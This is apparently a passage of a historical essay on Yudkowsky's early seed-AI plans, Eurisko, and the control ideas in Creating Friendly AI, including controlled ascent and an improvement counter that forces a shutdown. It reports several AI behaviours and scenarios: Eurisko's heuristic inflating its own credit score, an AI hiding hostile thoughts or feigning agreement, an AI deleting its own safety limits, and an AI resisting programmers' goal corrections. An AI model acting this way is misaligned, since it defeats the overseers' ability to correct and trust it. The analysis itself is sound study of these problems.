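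He believed that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to build. He proposed publishing the core of the AI as open-source software, which anyone can use, inspect and improve, as volunteers had done with the Linux operating system. Companies would build products on it, and their profits would pay for further development.

The language, called Flare, would store programs, their data and their running state in XML, a text format that lets people label any piece of data. Programmers, or other programs, could then add notes about what a piece of code was for. Yudkowsky had half a megabyte of design notes but no finished design, and accused himself of "the sin of aggravated vaporware", meaning promoting software that does not exist.

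The open-source AI, Aicore, would consist of modules he called "domdules", each covering one domain. A module would represent the things in its domain, notice simple facts about them, understand how those facts related to a goal, and invent designs to meet it. A programmer might write a module for a company's cash flow and connect it to Aicore's general abilities in planning and prediction. If the AI had already learned to look for anomalies elsewhere, it would need only a little experience to find them in cash flow.

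Yudkowsky wanted to sell Aicore as a way to make software cheaper to write and repair, rather than as a replacement for human experts. The promise of replacing experts had attracted investors to AI before and disappointed them. Information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a modest saving would be worth a great deal. He also thought code suited AI especially well. People have a visual cortex for seeing but no equivalent for code, and he compared a human programmer to a blind painter who works pixel by pixel. An AI with a "codic cortex" would be commercially useful and on its way to understanding its own code.

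The next major step was a self-optimising compiler, an idea he credited to the programmer Dan Clemmensen. A compiler translates code written by people into instructions a machine can run. Code that is easy to understand and change tends to run slowly, while fast machine code is very hard to read. A compiler that understood a program's purpose could translate in both directions. The AI could then keep its own code in a form it understood, run it at full speed, and improve any part of it.

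Yudkowsky did not expect this to start an intelligence explosion on its own. He thought it would probably produce a highly optimised program that still lacked the creativity to invent a new kind of design. For example, an ordinary compiler can compile a faster version of itself, but the new version produces the same output as the old one, so repeating the process gains nothing.

Yudkowsky planned for the creativity to come from Elisson, the seed AI. Researchers would build it from the best version of Aicore, explain to it every level of its design and the reasons behind it, and give it the goal of thinking better. If it showed flashes of real intelligence but seemed short of computing power, they would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, for perhaps a couple of million dollars. He expected a hard takeoff once the AI came near human level.

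As evidence, he offered the "historical fact" that Cro-Magnons (modern humans) are better programmers than Neanderthals. Like Good's baby Newton, the comparison suggests that small differences between brains matter, but it does not address Hanson's objection that improvements may get harder to find.

The AI would need a way to act on the world, so Yudkowsky wanted a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a protein synthesis machine. He expected the AI to use these to develop full nanotechnology in a couple of days, or a couple of weeks at most. Its microscopic machines would multiply unseen, and the AI would reveal itself only once there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.

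An earlier version of the plan was even faster. In *The next 100 months*, a post to the Extropians' list, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined the institute running its seed AI on 8 January 2008, using spare computing power donated by people around the world. The AI begins rewriting itself at 9 a.m., controls the basement laboratory by 10, and completes the Singularity by 2 p.m., leaving "No time to panic." By January 2000 he had dropped the idea of using donated computing power, mainly because such a public project would be an easy target for regulation and protest.

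Yudkowsky had several fallbacks in case nanotechnology came first. One was to design space stations in advance, so that at least part of humanity would survive a war. He thought the most effective was to design a seed AI too inefficient for existing computers, and run it as soon as nanotechnology produced much faster ones. He compared this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. By his figures, it examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, so brute force made up for a great lack of intelligence.

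### Eurisko, the plan's best example

Yudkowsky took Eurisko, which he called the best existing example of a seed AI, as evidence that a program could improve itself. He wanted the first version of Aicore to match or exceed it. He also found it comforting that nobody else had tried to build a complete artificial mind because, as he saw it, this meant there was only one past attempt, which "did pretty well", rather than a long history of failure.

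Eurisko's author, Douglas Lenat of Stanford University, first wrote a program called AM (Automated Mathematician). According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was to look for extreme examples. After AM arrived at the idea of divisors, it used this rule to pick out numbers with only two divisors, which are the primes. But after about 200 discoveries, it began to produce nonsense, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10%.

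Lenat concluded that AM's heuristics suited sets but not the arithmetic AM had discovered. When he added new heuristics by hand, the results improved slightly, so he designed Eurisko to find new heuristics by itself. Eurisko treated each heuristic as a concept it could examine, change and test like any other.

This was much harder than Lenat had expected. Lisp, the programming language he used, is closely related to mathematics, so when AM made small changes to the Lisp code for a mathematical idea, it often produced another sensible idea. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that heuristics have no such relationship to Lisp, so small changes to the code of a good heuristic almost always produced a useless one, or worse.

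Lenat solved this by splitting each heuristic, previously one large block of code, into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. Changing a single slot then usually produced a meaningful variation on the original rule. Eurisko's ability to improve its heuristics therefore depended on a language Lenat had developed for the purpose. Yudkowsky planned Flare and the domdules on a similar principle, so that an AI could understand changes to its own code.

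Eurisko's greatest success was in Traveller, a science fiction war game in which players design a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat gave it 146 concepts from the game and let it simulate about 10,000 battles. After each battle, it analysed the results and adjusted its fleet. Each concept had a numerical worth, and when Eurisko found that armour protected well against energy guns, the worth of those guns fell from 500 to 100.

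Most players at the 1981 championship in San Mateo, California, brought fleets of about 20 agile ships with large guns and light armour. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In its first battle it lost 50 ships but destroyed 19 of its opponent's 20. Johnson reports that most opponents surrendered within minutes. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week beforehand, but Eurisko won again because the heuristics it had learned were general enough to apply under the new rules. The organisers then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if Eurisko won a third time, and he withdrew.

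Lenat credited himself with 60% of the win and Eurisko with 40%, and said neither could have won alone. He had left the program running overnight, and in the morning he encouraged its promising ideas and removed its mistakes. The fleet was an original design that the human players had missed, but a program that needed this much supervision had not come close to replacing its programmer.

Lenat also applied Eurisko to microchip design. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, which he wrote with Sutherland and Gibbons, reports three experiments that used Eurisko to invent three-dimensional electronic devices and yielded some novel designs and design rules. One of Eurisko's discoveries was a new memory cell, though Lenat noted that engineers could build it most efficiently on the surface of a Möbius strip, a loop with a half twist.

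Eurisko's attempts to change itself had mixed results. It made parts of its own Lisp code more efficient. Lenat also let it edit the control code that chose what it worked on and when, but these edits "always resulted in bugs". He blamed the program's poor grasp of programming and of how learning works. In one run, the worth score of a newly discovered heuristic kept rising, and Lenat thought Eurisko had found something valuable, but the heuristic was only finding other high-scoring concepts and adding its own name as their creator.

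The false credit exposes a problem with any self-improving program. The rules of Traveller determined whether a fleet had won a battle, but Eurisko had no independent test of whether a heuristic had made it better at discovery. It relied on an internal score, which a heuristic could raise without doing anything useful. Lenat could spot the false credit by reading the heuristic, but he could not have supervised a much larger or faster program in the same way.

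Lenat also had to encode the basic knowledge of each new domain by hand. Frustrated by this, he turned to Cyc, a project to give computers a vast store of common knowledge, which he hoped to eventually combine with Eurisko. His experience suggests that Eurisko could improve its rules within a domain for a while but could not supply the new knowledge it needed to keep improving. Yudkowsky proposed having thousands of volunteers and companies write the modules. This would have provided the labour, but people would still have done much of the improving.

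In 2000 nobody outside Lenat's circle could check how much of Eurisko's success came from the program, because he had kept the code to himself. Yudkowsky wrote that if it were available, a thousand programmers would be playing with it. Lenat later said that he had kept no copy. After his death in 2023, an archive of old Stanford files opened his password-protected directories. White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that a discussion that November led to a search for file names from Lenat's thesis, which turned up both AM and Eurisko. Another programmer, seveno4, has since published *EURISKO*, a version that runs on modern computers, so people can now study the program directly.

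### An institute, donors and a quiet launch

Yudkowsky estimated that about $100,000 would be enough to start, with $300,000 available to keep going for three years. That would pay for two developers, one working on Flare and Yudkowsky himself working on Aicore. With around $10 million the institute could hire full teams, and with $100 million or more it might beat the nanotechnology deadline. He planned to raise the money from private foundations and, above all, from rich people in Silicon Valley. He rejected venture capital because investors would want to keep the code secret, and he preferred one paid developer with a thousand volunteers to ten paid developers with none.

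Yudkowsky's main fear about the institute's board was that wealthy directors who had liked the idea of a Singularity in the abstract would panic when the AI was ready, or insist on giving it rules like Asimov's. To prevent this, he wanted the staff to be free to resign together and take the code with them. The institute would also publish its accounts and salaries so that a breakaway group could easily start again elsewhere.

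Yudkowsky argued that the final decisions about the AI should belong to whoever understood it best, because these were engineering questions and a vote, even by the whole planet, would only invite interference. He thought such an engineer was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal", and that this was enough. But an engineer who understands a machine can still give it goals that most people would reject, and knowing how the AI works does not settle whose wishes it should follow.

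The plan covers the AI's goals only briefly. Yudkowsky wanted the second version of Aicore to have a simple goal system and the third to have a fairly complete one, with nearly all the precautions a real AI would need. He treated war and political meddling as the main dangers and gave much less space to the possibility that a successful AI might itself cause a catastrophe. His detailed work on safeguards came in 2001.

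Yudkowsky wanted publicity to reach programmers and technology enthusiasts first, and estimated that one in a thousand readers would become a useful supporter. Articles for the general public would stay vague about the most alarming ideas and point to websites that explained them in full. He insisted that writers must not lie, and that readers who went on to the full story should not feel deceived. He would have preferred the wider public and politicians to take no interest until the Singularity was over, but conceded that this was probably impossible because somebody else would spread the idea.

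In case a government banned or restricted AI research, the project would keep copies of its work in several countries and be ready to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. As a last resort it could go underground, with anonymous contributors sending in encrypted code. Yudkowsky hoped legislators might give up on a ban if it would clearly just drive the work abroad. Vinge had predicted that bans would fail because somebody would always evade them, and Yudkowsky planned in detail how his project would evade one.

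### The Institute changes the plan

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. He then called much of the plan obsolete in a note he added to it. Under the new approach, a private team would build the seed AI in three stages, without open-source development and perhaps without an AI industry. The original plan remained as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than expected.

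The note attributes the change to a better understanding of seed AI, set out in a new version of his design. Yudkowsky (2000) announced that version in May in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, writing that the "theory of general intelligence has arrived", although he had published only its first parts. In January he had thought a mind was too complex for a single project to build. By the summer he planned for a few people to build one, even though no working program had shown that the task was easier.

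The change did remove the serious danger that an open-source Aicore would give every rival most of a seed AI, including rivals who took no interest in its goals. But secrecy also weakened the check that Yudkowsky had placed on the institute, since outsiders could no longer copy the code and continue without the institute. Without an industry, there would also be no commercial products along the way to show whether the approach worked.

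### How the plan turned out

The main forecast was badly wrong. Yudkowsky had given a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, but by late 2026 nobody had built the self-copying machines he feared, so the deadline that justified the race to build AI first did not exist. Programmers never adopted the Flare language, and nobody built Aicore or Elisson. Yudkowsky later described everything he had written in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete".

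Some of his commercial judgement was much better. Writing and repairing code became one of the most profitable uses of AI in the 2020s, and developers now use AI to build better AI, much as he had intended. His guess that AI would arrive in 2020 without special intervention was also fairly close, if one counts the large language models that appeared around then. He was right that an industry would have to pay for the work, but the Institute dropped that part of the plan within a year in favour of a small private team.

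Yudkowsky was wrong to expect that programmers would design a mind piece by piece and write its modules by hand. The successful systems learned to program from enormous quantities of existing text and code, which did not need to be in a special language. Their developers understand them far less well than he expected his engineers to understand Elisson, which undermines his argument for leaving the final decisions to whoever knows the system best.

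From 2001, the Institute increasingly saw itself in a race against other AI projects rather than nanotechnology. It wanted a Friendly AI to be built before somebody else built a dangerous one. The cryptographer Wei Dai has objected to this strategy since 2004, and repeated the objection in 2025. Dai thinks that making an AI's goals safe involves philosophical problems too hard to solve against a deadline. A team building a Friendly AI has to solve them while keeping up with careless rivals, so it will probably either lose the race or cut corners. Dai has preferred to gain time, for instance by raising human intelligence first, as Vinge had suggested.

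One rule in "The Plan to Singularity" (2000) was to assume that in any large group, at least one person will do whatever you are afraid of. By that rule, someone will build an unsafe AI even if a careful team stands aside. This justifies the careful team in racing only if it has a realistic chance of winning and its efforts do not make the others go faster. The Singularity Institute never came close to building a seed AI. Now called MIRI, it acknowledges that it originally aimed to speed AI up, and it campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

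## Creating Friendly AI: preparing for the fastest takeoff

"The Plan to Singularity" (2000) gave little space to the AI's goals. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which the Singularity Institute published that June, is a text of nearly 300 pages about them. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to be Friendly from the time it could make plans in the real world, and to stay Friendly however far it advanced. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false.

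Most of *Creating Friendly AI* describes how to build the AI's goals. Yudkowsky first had to decide how bad conditions might get while those goals still had to hold.

### Two kinds of caution

Yudkowsky explained his answer with the example of a toll bridge. If the best guess is 10,000 crossings a day, the cautious assumption for the bridge's investors is 5,000, because they will lose money if too few people pay the toll. The engineers need to be sure the bridge will stand, so their cautious assumption is 100,000 crossings, most of them by fifteen-ton trucks.

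Futurists tend to be cautious in the investors' way. A forecaster who wants to sound sober predicts that AI will improve slowly, need human help and stay within reach of the off switch. For someone designing a safe AI these assumptions are reckless, because a design that relies on them fails if they turn out to be wrong. A conservative assumption, as Yudkowsky used the term, is the one that puts the most strain on the safety design, whether or not it is the likeliest. He set out the two kinds of caution in pairs, including these four:

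| | Cautious forecast | Conservative assumption for Friendly AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The takeoff lasts months or years | The takeoff lasts hours or weeks |
| Human involvement | Self-improvement is slow and needs human help or work in the real world | The AI redesigns itself rapidly, perhaps with no human input |
| Balance of power | The AI has to cooperate with people to succeed and survive | The AI has its own nanotechnology and does not need people |
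| Chances to correct errors | Someone can switch off the first version if it goes wrong | The first version must reach superhuman intelligence without a single irreversible error |

He also assumed that a self-modifying program with no general intelligence could start the process, while a cautious forecaster would expect it to begin near human level. A further list covers problems inside the project: hardware errors and software bugs; an AI that could probably hide hostile thoughts if it tried; possibly millions of AIs, any one of which could do severe damage; and fundamental philosophical mistakes by the programmers.

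An AI that stays Friendly when it has nanotechnology will probably also be safe in charge of a city's traffic, but the reverse does not follow. Yudkowsky compared this to a bridge built for tanks, which a minivan can also cross. The same reasoning applies to the speed of a takeoff. Goals that survive a takeoff of one day should also survive one of ten years, which gives the programmers far more time to check them.

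### Small chances and large stakes

Yudkowsky's other reason to prepare for the extreme case was the number of people it could affect. A failure in a traffic-control AI would endanger a few million drivers and pedestrians, while an AI with nanotechnology could affect everyone alive, about six billion people in 2001. To a strict utilitarian, a 0.1% chance of affecting six billion people matters as much as the certainty of affecting six million. Yudkowsky did not consider himself a strict utilitarian, and concluded only that planners should consider a scenario's stakes as well as its probability.

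That much is hard to dispute, but it gives little guidance unless there is some basis for the 0.1%, which Yudkowsky chose only as an illustration. At one in a million, the extreme case would weigh as much as 6,000 people, and the traffic system would deserve a thousand times more attention. At 10%, it would weigh as much as 600 million. Nobody in 2001 had evidence for picking one of these figures over the others. A tiny probability is also easy to offset by enlarging the stakes, for instance by counting everyone who might ever live.

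In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky about the intelligence explosion, Hanson raised this difficulty with an imaginary company called UberTool, which expects enormous gains from tools that improve one another. He asked what would justify giving such a plan even a tiny probability of success.

One way out is to stop relying on tiny probabilities. In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI used the toll bridge to criticise machine learning researchers who confuse a modest forecast with a careful decision. The post concerns risks of around one in ten, and Bensinger declined to argue that a very unlikely catastrophe deserves priority because of its size. He cites a 2022 survey in which 48% of responding researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad long-term outcome, such as human extinction.

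Readers pointed out that only 17% of the researchers contacted had replied, and that those who were worried may have been more willing to reply. The survey also collected opinions, so it shows that many specialists took the risk seriously but does not measure the risk. Another reader complained that planning for an AI that invents nanotechnology is like worrying that a bridge will make its traffic a million times faster. This objection to the bridge analogy is reasonable, because engineers base their safety margins on long experience of bridges and trucks, and nobody has experience of superhuman AI.

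The stakes argument also leaves out how much good the preparation would do. Suppose a year of work would cut the chance of disaster by ten percentage points for the traffic system, but by only a thousandth of a percentage point for the superhuman AI, because nobody yet knows how to build one. With Yudkowsky's 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be 600,000 for the work on traffic and 60 for the work on superhuman AI. Other guesses reverse the result, but the choice depends on some estimate of this kind as well as on the stakes.

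Preparing for the fastest takeoff should also help with slower ones, but a slow takeoff can bring problems of its own. Companies and governments would own powerful AIs for years, and the danger might come from what the owners want. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thought the Institute had neglected this. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) predicted that wealthy organisations would own the largest AIs and give them goals of profit or power. He thought the Institute had left its key terms so loose that these organisations could define them as they liked.

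In the discussion that followed, according to Hibbard, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that the two sides disagreed partly because they expected AI to advance at different speeds. This seems right, because if an AI surpasses everyone within hours, its owners have no time to exploit it, and the outcome depends on the goals it already has. But if the process takes decades, ownership matters a great deal, and a design for the fastest takeoff doesn't address it.

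Early preparation can also be wasted if people prepare for the wrong machine. In Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt doubted that developers must build safety in from the ground up. He thought the more technical safety research people do, the later in development they can add the results. That view favours general research over a complete design for a machine that does not exist. Yudkowsky's 2001 design assumed an AI whose programmers could read and edit its goals directly. The large neural networks of the 2020s have no list of goals to edit, so much of his detailed engineering no longer applies.

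### How much caution is too much

A planner can always assume a worse case, and Yudkowsky admitted that assumptions can become "so conservative that the problem becomes impossible". If a program was stupid enough when its takeoff began, he was not sure that any amount of programming or training could give it structures that would last until it was superhuman. He also thought that developing AI through a diverse population of interacting, evolving programs would make Friendliness substantially harder.

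Both of these cases appear among his conservative assumptions. Other assumptions are nearly impossible to plan for in combination. If the AI can hide its thoughts, the programmers have made a fundamental mistake, and they get only one attempt, it is hard to see how they would find the mistake in time. No design could be sure of meeting every item on the lists at once, so the items are more useful as separate tests, each of which might expose a weakness.

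Yudkowsky's rule was to overdesign wherever it took little extra effort. He expected AI to run on ordinary multiprocessor computers, for example, but thought it fair to demand methods that would also work on hardware prone to radiation errors. A goal system that a few flipped bits can corrupt would probably not survive the AI's redesign of its own mind either. He expected error tolerance to be fairly easy to achieve once the AI could write the code. He wanted his colleagues to "oversolve" the problem because something unplanned always happens.

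Yudkowsky's margin of safety was smaller than the toll bridge analogy suggests, however. The bridge engineers plan for ten times the traffic they expect. Yudkowsky considered a hard takeoff, within hours or weeks, the most likely outcome as well as the conservative assumption, so designing for one meant planning for what he expected.

His argument also depends mostly on the forecast. Anyone who accepts it has an ordinary reason to prepare for a hard takeoff. Without it, the case for preparing requires multiplying small probabilities by large populations, and the reader still needs to know what probability to use. By 2008, when Hanson challenged the forecast at length, Yudkowsky no longer insisted on the extreme speed. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he wrote that his core argument did not depend on a one-week takeoff and would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years.

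### Eurisko and the atmosphere

If a program without general intelligence might take off, precautions have to begin very early. Yudkowsky wanted safeguards in place before a hard takeoff became even remotely possible. He thought Douglas Lenat had therefore taken a real though tiny risk by switching on Eurisko. Nobody had run a system like it before, so nobody could be sure it would stall. The only safeguard was that a hard takeoff was in fact impossible, because Eurisko's design included nothing that would have guided one.

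Yudkowsky compared this with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Some of its physicists asked whether a nuclear explosion might fuse the nitrogen in the air and ignite the whole atmosphere. Yudkowsky cited an alleged estimate of three chances in a million. That figure is doubtful because it goes back to a 1959 magazine interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, who gave it as the highest risk at which he would have let the work continue.

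Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the physicists' calculations in 1946 and found that the hot gas would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. For Yudkowsky, the important thing was that the physicists had taken a remote danger seriously enough to write a paper about it. It disturbed him that, as far as he knew, nobody had thought of Eurisko as a risk at all.

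This is a fair criticism of AI researchers' habits, but Lenat could not have written an equivalent paper. The physicists could estimate how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse and how quickly a hot gas radiates its energy away. Yudkowsky suggested that a seed AI has a threshold of intelligence, much as a bomb has a critical mass. But nobody knew how to measure how close a program was to that threshold, so Lenat could only have run Eurisko and watched what happened. One harmless run is little evidence that the next program, which may be more capable, will be harmless too.

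### A pause during the takeoff

Yudkowsky worried that an AI might take off before its programmers had finished making it Friendly. A hard takeoff becomes possible when the AI has enough computing power and is good enough at rewriting its own code, and neither condition depends on progress toward Friendliness. The danger would be greater if AI arrived late, because faster computers would allow a less intelligent program to take off and would also speed up the takeoff.

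Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a "controlled ascent," in which the AI deliberately stops improving itself for a while so that its programmers can catch up. He described it as "Slow down and ask for directions." The pause had to be temporary, because he thought an AI would eventually see a permanent delay, or an endless series of short ones, as an excuse for lost nerve. He expected to be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during the pause.

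The programmers would also have to finish their work before the AI outgrew their help. Yudkowsky expected an AI in a hard takeoff to reach a point, which he called the Bayesian Boundary, where it understood people well enough to anticipate anything its programmers might tell it, so their instructions would give it almost no new information. A well-designed AI would act on whatever the programmers would have said for good reasons, but they could no longer correct a faulty one by talking to it.

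The length of the pause would depend partly on the public mood, since news of a takeoff might start a worldwide panic. The Institute hoped to employ a "Friendship Evangelist", an expert who would help other AI projects with their safeguards. If a takeoff began at one of those projects, Yudkowsky wanted the project to call the Evangelist, who should tell nobody else, including him. Secrecy might prevent a panic, but it would also leave a few programmers to find any remaining errors on their own, when outside reviewers would be most useful.

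### Counting improvements

For primitive AIs, Yudkowsky designed a simple mechanism that required no new research. His example is a program similar to Eurisko that makes about 1,000 improvements on a normal day. Improvements include new or refined rules of thumb, successful changes to settings, and discoveries. A counter tracks how many have not been reviewed. Once the programmers have examined the system and are satisfied, they enter a command that approves the changes so far.

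At 10,000 unreviewed improvements, the program sends its programmers a mild alert. At 50,000, about fifty days' normal work, it stops trying to improve itself but keeps running. Some automatic learning may continue, so at 51,000 it saves its state and shuts down. Yudkowsky first considered shutting it down at 50,000, but thought this would be an overreaction. For an AI of intermediate ability, he suggested making the steps at 50,000 and 51,000 part of its own goals. Separate code would force a shutdown at 51,050 if the AI had not already shut down.

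The counter checks the total after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour. The limits are otherwise fairly loose. If the programmers take two weeks off, the program will make about 14,000 improvements at its normal rate, which triggers an alert but doesn't stop it. If it speeds up to 10,000 an hour while they are watching, they can keep approving the changes. Without their approval, it stops after five hours.

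A simple model shows how much depends on careful review. Suppose the program's speed doubles after every 10,000 improvements. If the first 10,000 take ten days, the next 10,000 take five, and an infinite number would be complete by the end of day 20. If nobody changes the counter, the program stops at 50,000 improvements, 15 hours before the end of day 20.

If the programmers approve everything at the end of each day out of habit, the count does not reach 50,000 until 45 minutes before the end, when the program is running at 512 times its original speed. It reaches the forced shutdown only about three minutes later. The programmers do get one clear warning, because the program makes 10,000 improvements on day 19 alone, just enough to trigger the alert.

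Yudkowsky acknowledged that the improvement counter would miss a takeoff that came from better improvements rather than more of them, and that it would not stop an AI that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. He still thought it gave 90% of the possible benefit for 10% of the effort. Almost every alarm would be false, but he wanted programmers to be present even for an ordinary burst of progress, including one at 3 a.m.

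Another gap is that a program's record of its improvements can be badly wrong, as happened with the Eurisko rule that gained false credit. A count could also be too low, for instance if the program combined thousands of changes into one rewrite.

### Why the AI has to agree

This kind of counter works only on an AI that does not understand it. As Yudkowsky noted, a somewhat cleverer AI might innocently remove an unexplained limit in its code as a bug. A mature AI would notice that it had lost eight hours, or that something had switched off its self-improvement, and could reasonably conclude this was a fault to repair. He argued that, beyond a certain point, safeguards must be cooperative, meaning the AI's own goals must give it a reason to respect them.

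In Yudkowsky's proposal, a Friendly AI improves itself because it expects to do more good as a result. It also accepts that its goals may contain errors it cannot see, and that its programmers can help to correct them. If its abilities grow much faster than their guidance, further growth makes a harmful outcome more likely, so the AI should stop wanting it. In his illustration, the value the AI places on further growth falls from +1,000 to −100 when it passes 50,000 unreviewed improvements, and to −10,000 when it passes 51,000. The improvements it has already made keep their value, so it does not try to undo them.

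An AI that understood this reasoning might not only obey a counter but also tell the programmers if it noticed changes building up in some obscure part of itself. The forced shutdown is harder to reconcile with cooperation, because it works better if the AI does not know about it. Yudkowsky allowed it only if the AI, on finding out later, would agree that it had been fallible enough at the time to need the shutdown.

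Good's plan to ask a docile machine how to control it was circular, and controlled ascent is nearly circular too, because an AI that willingly stops when its programmers fall behind already has much of the character they are trying to give it. Yudkowsky recognised this, and thought an AI that could work out the need for a pause by itself could probably handle any takeoff safely. But an AI needs much less to accept the reason for a pause when its programmers explain it. It has to doubt its own goals and treat what the programmers tell it as evidence about the right ones.

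The pause is therefore useful for AIs that can be trusted to stop but not yet to continue alone. Nobody knew how long an AI would stay at that stage, or whether it would pass through it at all. The programmers would also have trouble recognising the stage. Yudkowsky conservatively assumed that an AI could probably hide hostile thoughts. A hostile AI would also have good reason to pretend to agree.

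### Lighter rules for companies

Yudkowsky held projects to different standards. Because the Institute intended to build a seed AI, he thought it should give its AI as much Friendliness as a mind of that intelligence could usefully hold. It should add each feature at least two steps before it became necessary, and attempt the last 10% of the work even if that took 90% of the effort.

He recommended less for companies, even those that believed their AI had a serious chance of passing human level. A company should add each structural feature one step before the AI's development required it. For example, just before an AI becomes able to resist changes to its goals, the company should make it accept that those goals may be wrong. For the detailed content of the AI's values, the company should supply the 10% that achieves 90% of the effect.

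His reasoning was partly commercial, since a company does not want its data-analysis software to argue with the chief executive that layoffs might be unFriendly. He asked mainly for designs that programmers could extend later, such as a single goal system that the AI could understand and improve. But he wanted the counter in every program capable of recursive self-improvement, however primitive.

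This advice fits poorly with planning for the worst case. If one hostile AI can do severe damage, the weakest safeguards matter most, and companies have far more money and computers than a small nonprofit. Yudkowsky conceded that a company caught in a hard takeoff would have much work left, and that a quick controlled ascent might be impossible. His best defence was that in 2001 no commercial system was likely to threaten humanity, and companies would probably have ignored a more expensive standard. The recommendation made sense as a start, provided that companies did more as their AIs improved.

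Companies did build the leading AIs, and in 2026 one of them adopted a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that his company, Anthropic, will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Like controlled ascent, the delay is supposed to give safety work time to catch up, but it applies to every new frontier model, whether or not progress has suddenly accelerated, and it does not need the AI's agreement. It also assumes that the dangerous improvements come from one model to the next, so it doesn't cover the case Yudkowsky feared most, where a single AI transforms itself within hours.

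## Friendly AI goals and Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Controlled ascent depends on an AI that doubts its own goals, and most of *Creating Friendly AI* explains how to build one. Yudkowsky conservatively assumed that nobody could restrain a superhuman machine by force, so he wanted one that would choose to stay benevolent every time it redesigned its own mind.

### Why the Institute rejected rules and restraint

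*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) argued that an AI that understands the effects of rewriting itself will usually keep the goals it has. It compared such an AI to Gandhi being offered an imaginary pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it, because he does not want to kill people now and can see what the pill would do. If the AI's goals are bad, adding a "conscience module" to hold them in check only gives the AI an obstacle to remove.

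Giving the AI a few fixed rules as its goals has other problems. Yudkowsky asked whether a doctor is unfriendly to give a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has requested it with informed consent. An absolute ban on killing humans would forbid this, though such a ban appeals to people because any exception might become a loophole. Rules also go out of date. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that an AI built with the moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to restore slavery. Random changes to its values would probably be even worse, so they wanted an AI whose values could improve as human morality has.

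A list also leaves things out. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) observed that human psychology has hundreds of drives. Even if programmers managed to copy ten of them into an AI, it would disregard the others. His example was *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people from pain and danger but care nothing for their liberty.

Sceptics could raise a similar problem with any one-paragraph definition of Friendliness. In an example that Yudkowsky discussed in 2001, an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, turns the Solar System into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the community behind the proof-checking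 language Lean, certified the proof. The proof did not need a Solar System of hardware, but it does not test the example's point, which concerns a far more powerful AI whose only goal is the answer.

Yudkowsky replied that the story is alarming only because everyone who hears it, including the sceptic, knows that the AI has behaved badly. People already know enough to judge such cases, though they cannot write all of that knowledge down. He wanted to build an AI that could acquire that knowledge and would want to.

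### Content, acquisition and structure

Yudkowsky divided the work of building a Friendly AI into three problems. Content is the problem of getting a particular decision right, such as whether a doctor may give an injection. Acquisition is the problem of building an AI that can learn what is Friendly. Structure is the problem of building an AI that has the goal of learning it.

He thought people spent far too much time arguing about content. If an AI could correct its mistakes, an error in content was a small risk, and programmers who answered its questions by instinct might do as well as those with a theory. Acquisition was probably harder than structure in absolute terms, but an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would already be good at learning. Structure was the only one of the three problems unique to Friendly AI, because a very capable learner might understand human morality perfectly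 without having the goal of following it.

This distinction has held up better than most of the 2001 text. Language models of the 2020s learned a great deal about human moral judgement from ordinary writing, but researchers still have trouble determining what goals these models have.

### How the AI handles a programmer's mistake

A slightly extended version of one of Yudkowsky's examples illustrates the structure he proposed. A programmer tells a traffic AI, one vehicle at a time, to get each vehicle to its destination at 40 miles per hour, but types 39 by mistake for vehicle 4,145.

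If the AI treats whatever she types as the definition of its goal, 39 is correct because she typed it. The AI also has a reason to resist when she tries to fix the error. Suppose it is certain of three goals and she wants to delete one. It predicts that its future self will pursue all three if it stops her and only two if it lets her, so stopping her better serves its present goals. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro later developed a more general argument of this kind.

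Yudkowsky's first remedy was external reference semantics. Under this scheme, the AI's goal refers to something outside the AI, and the AI's current description of that goal may be wrong. The AI treats the programmer's statements as evidence about the goal, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature.

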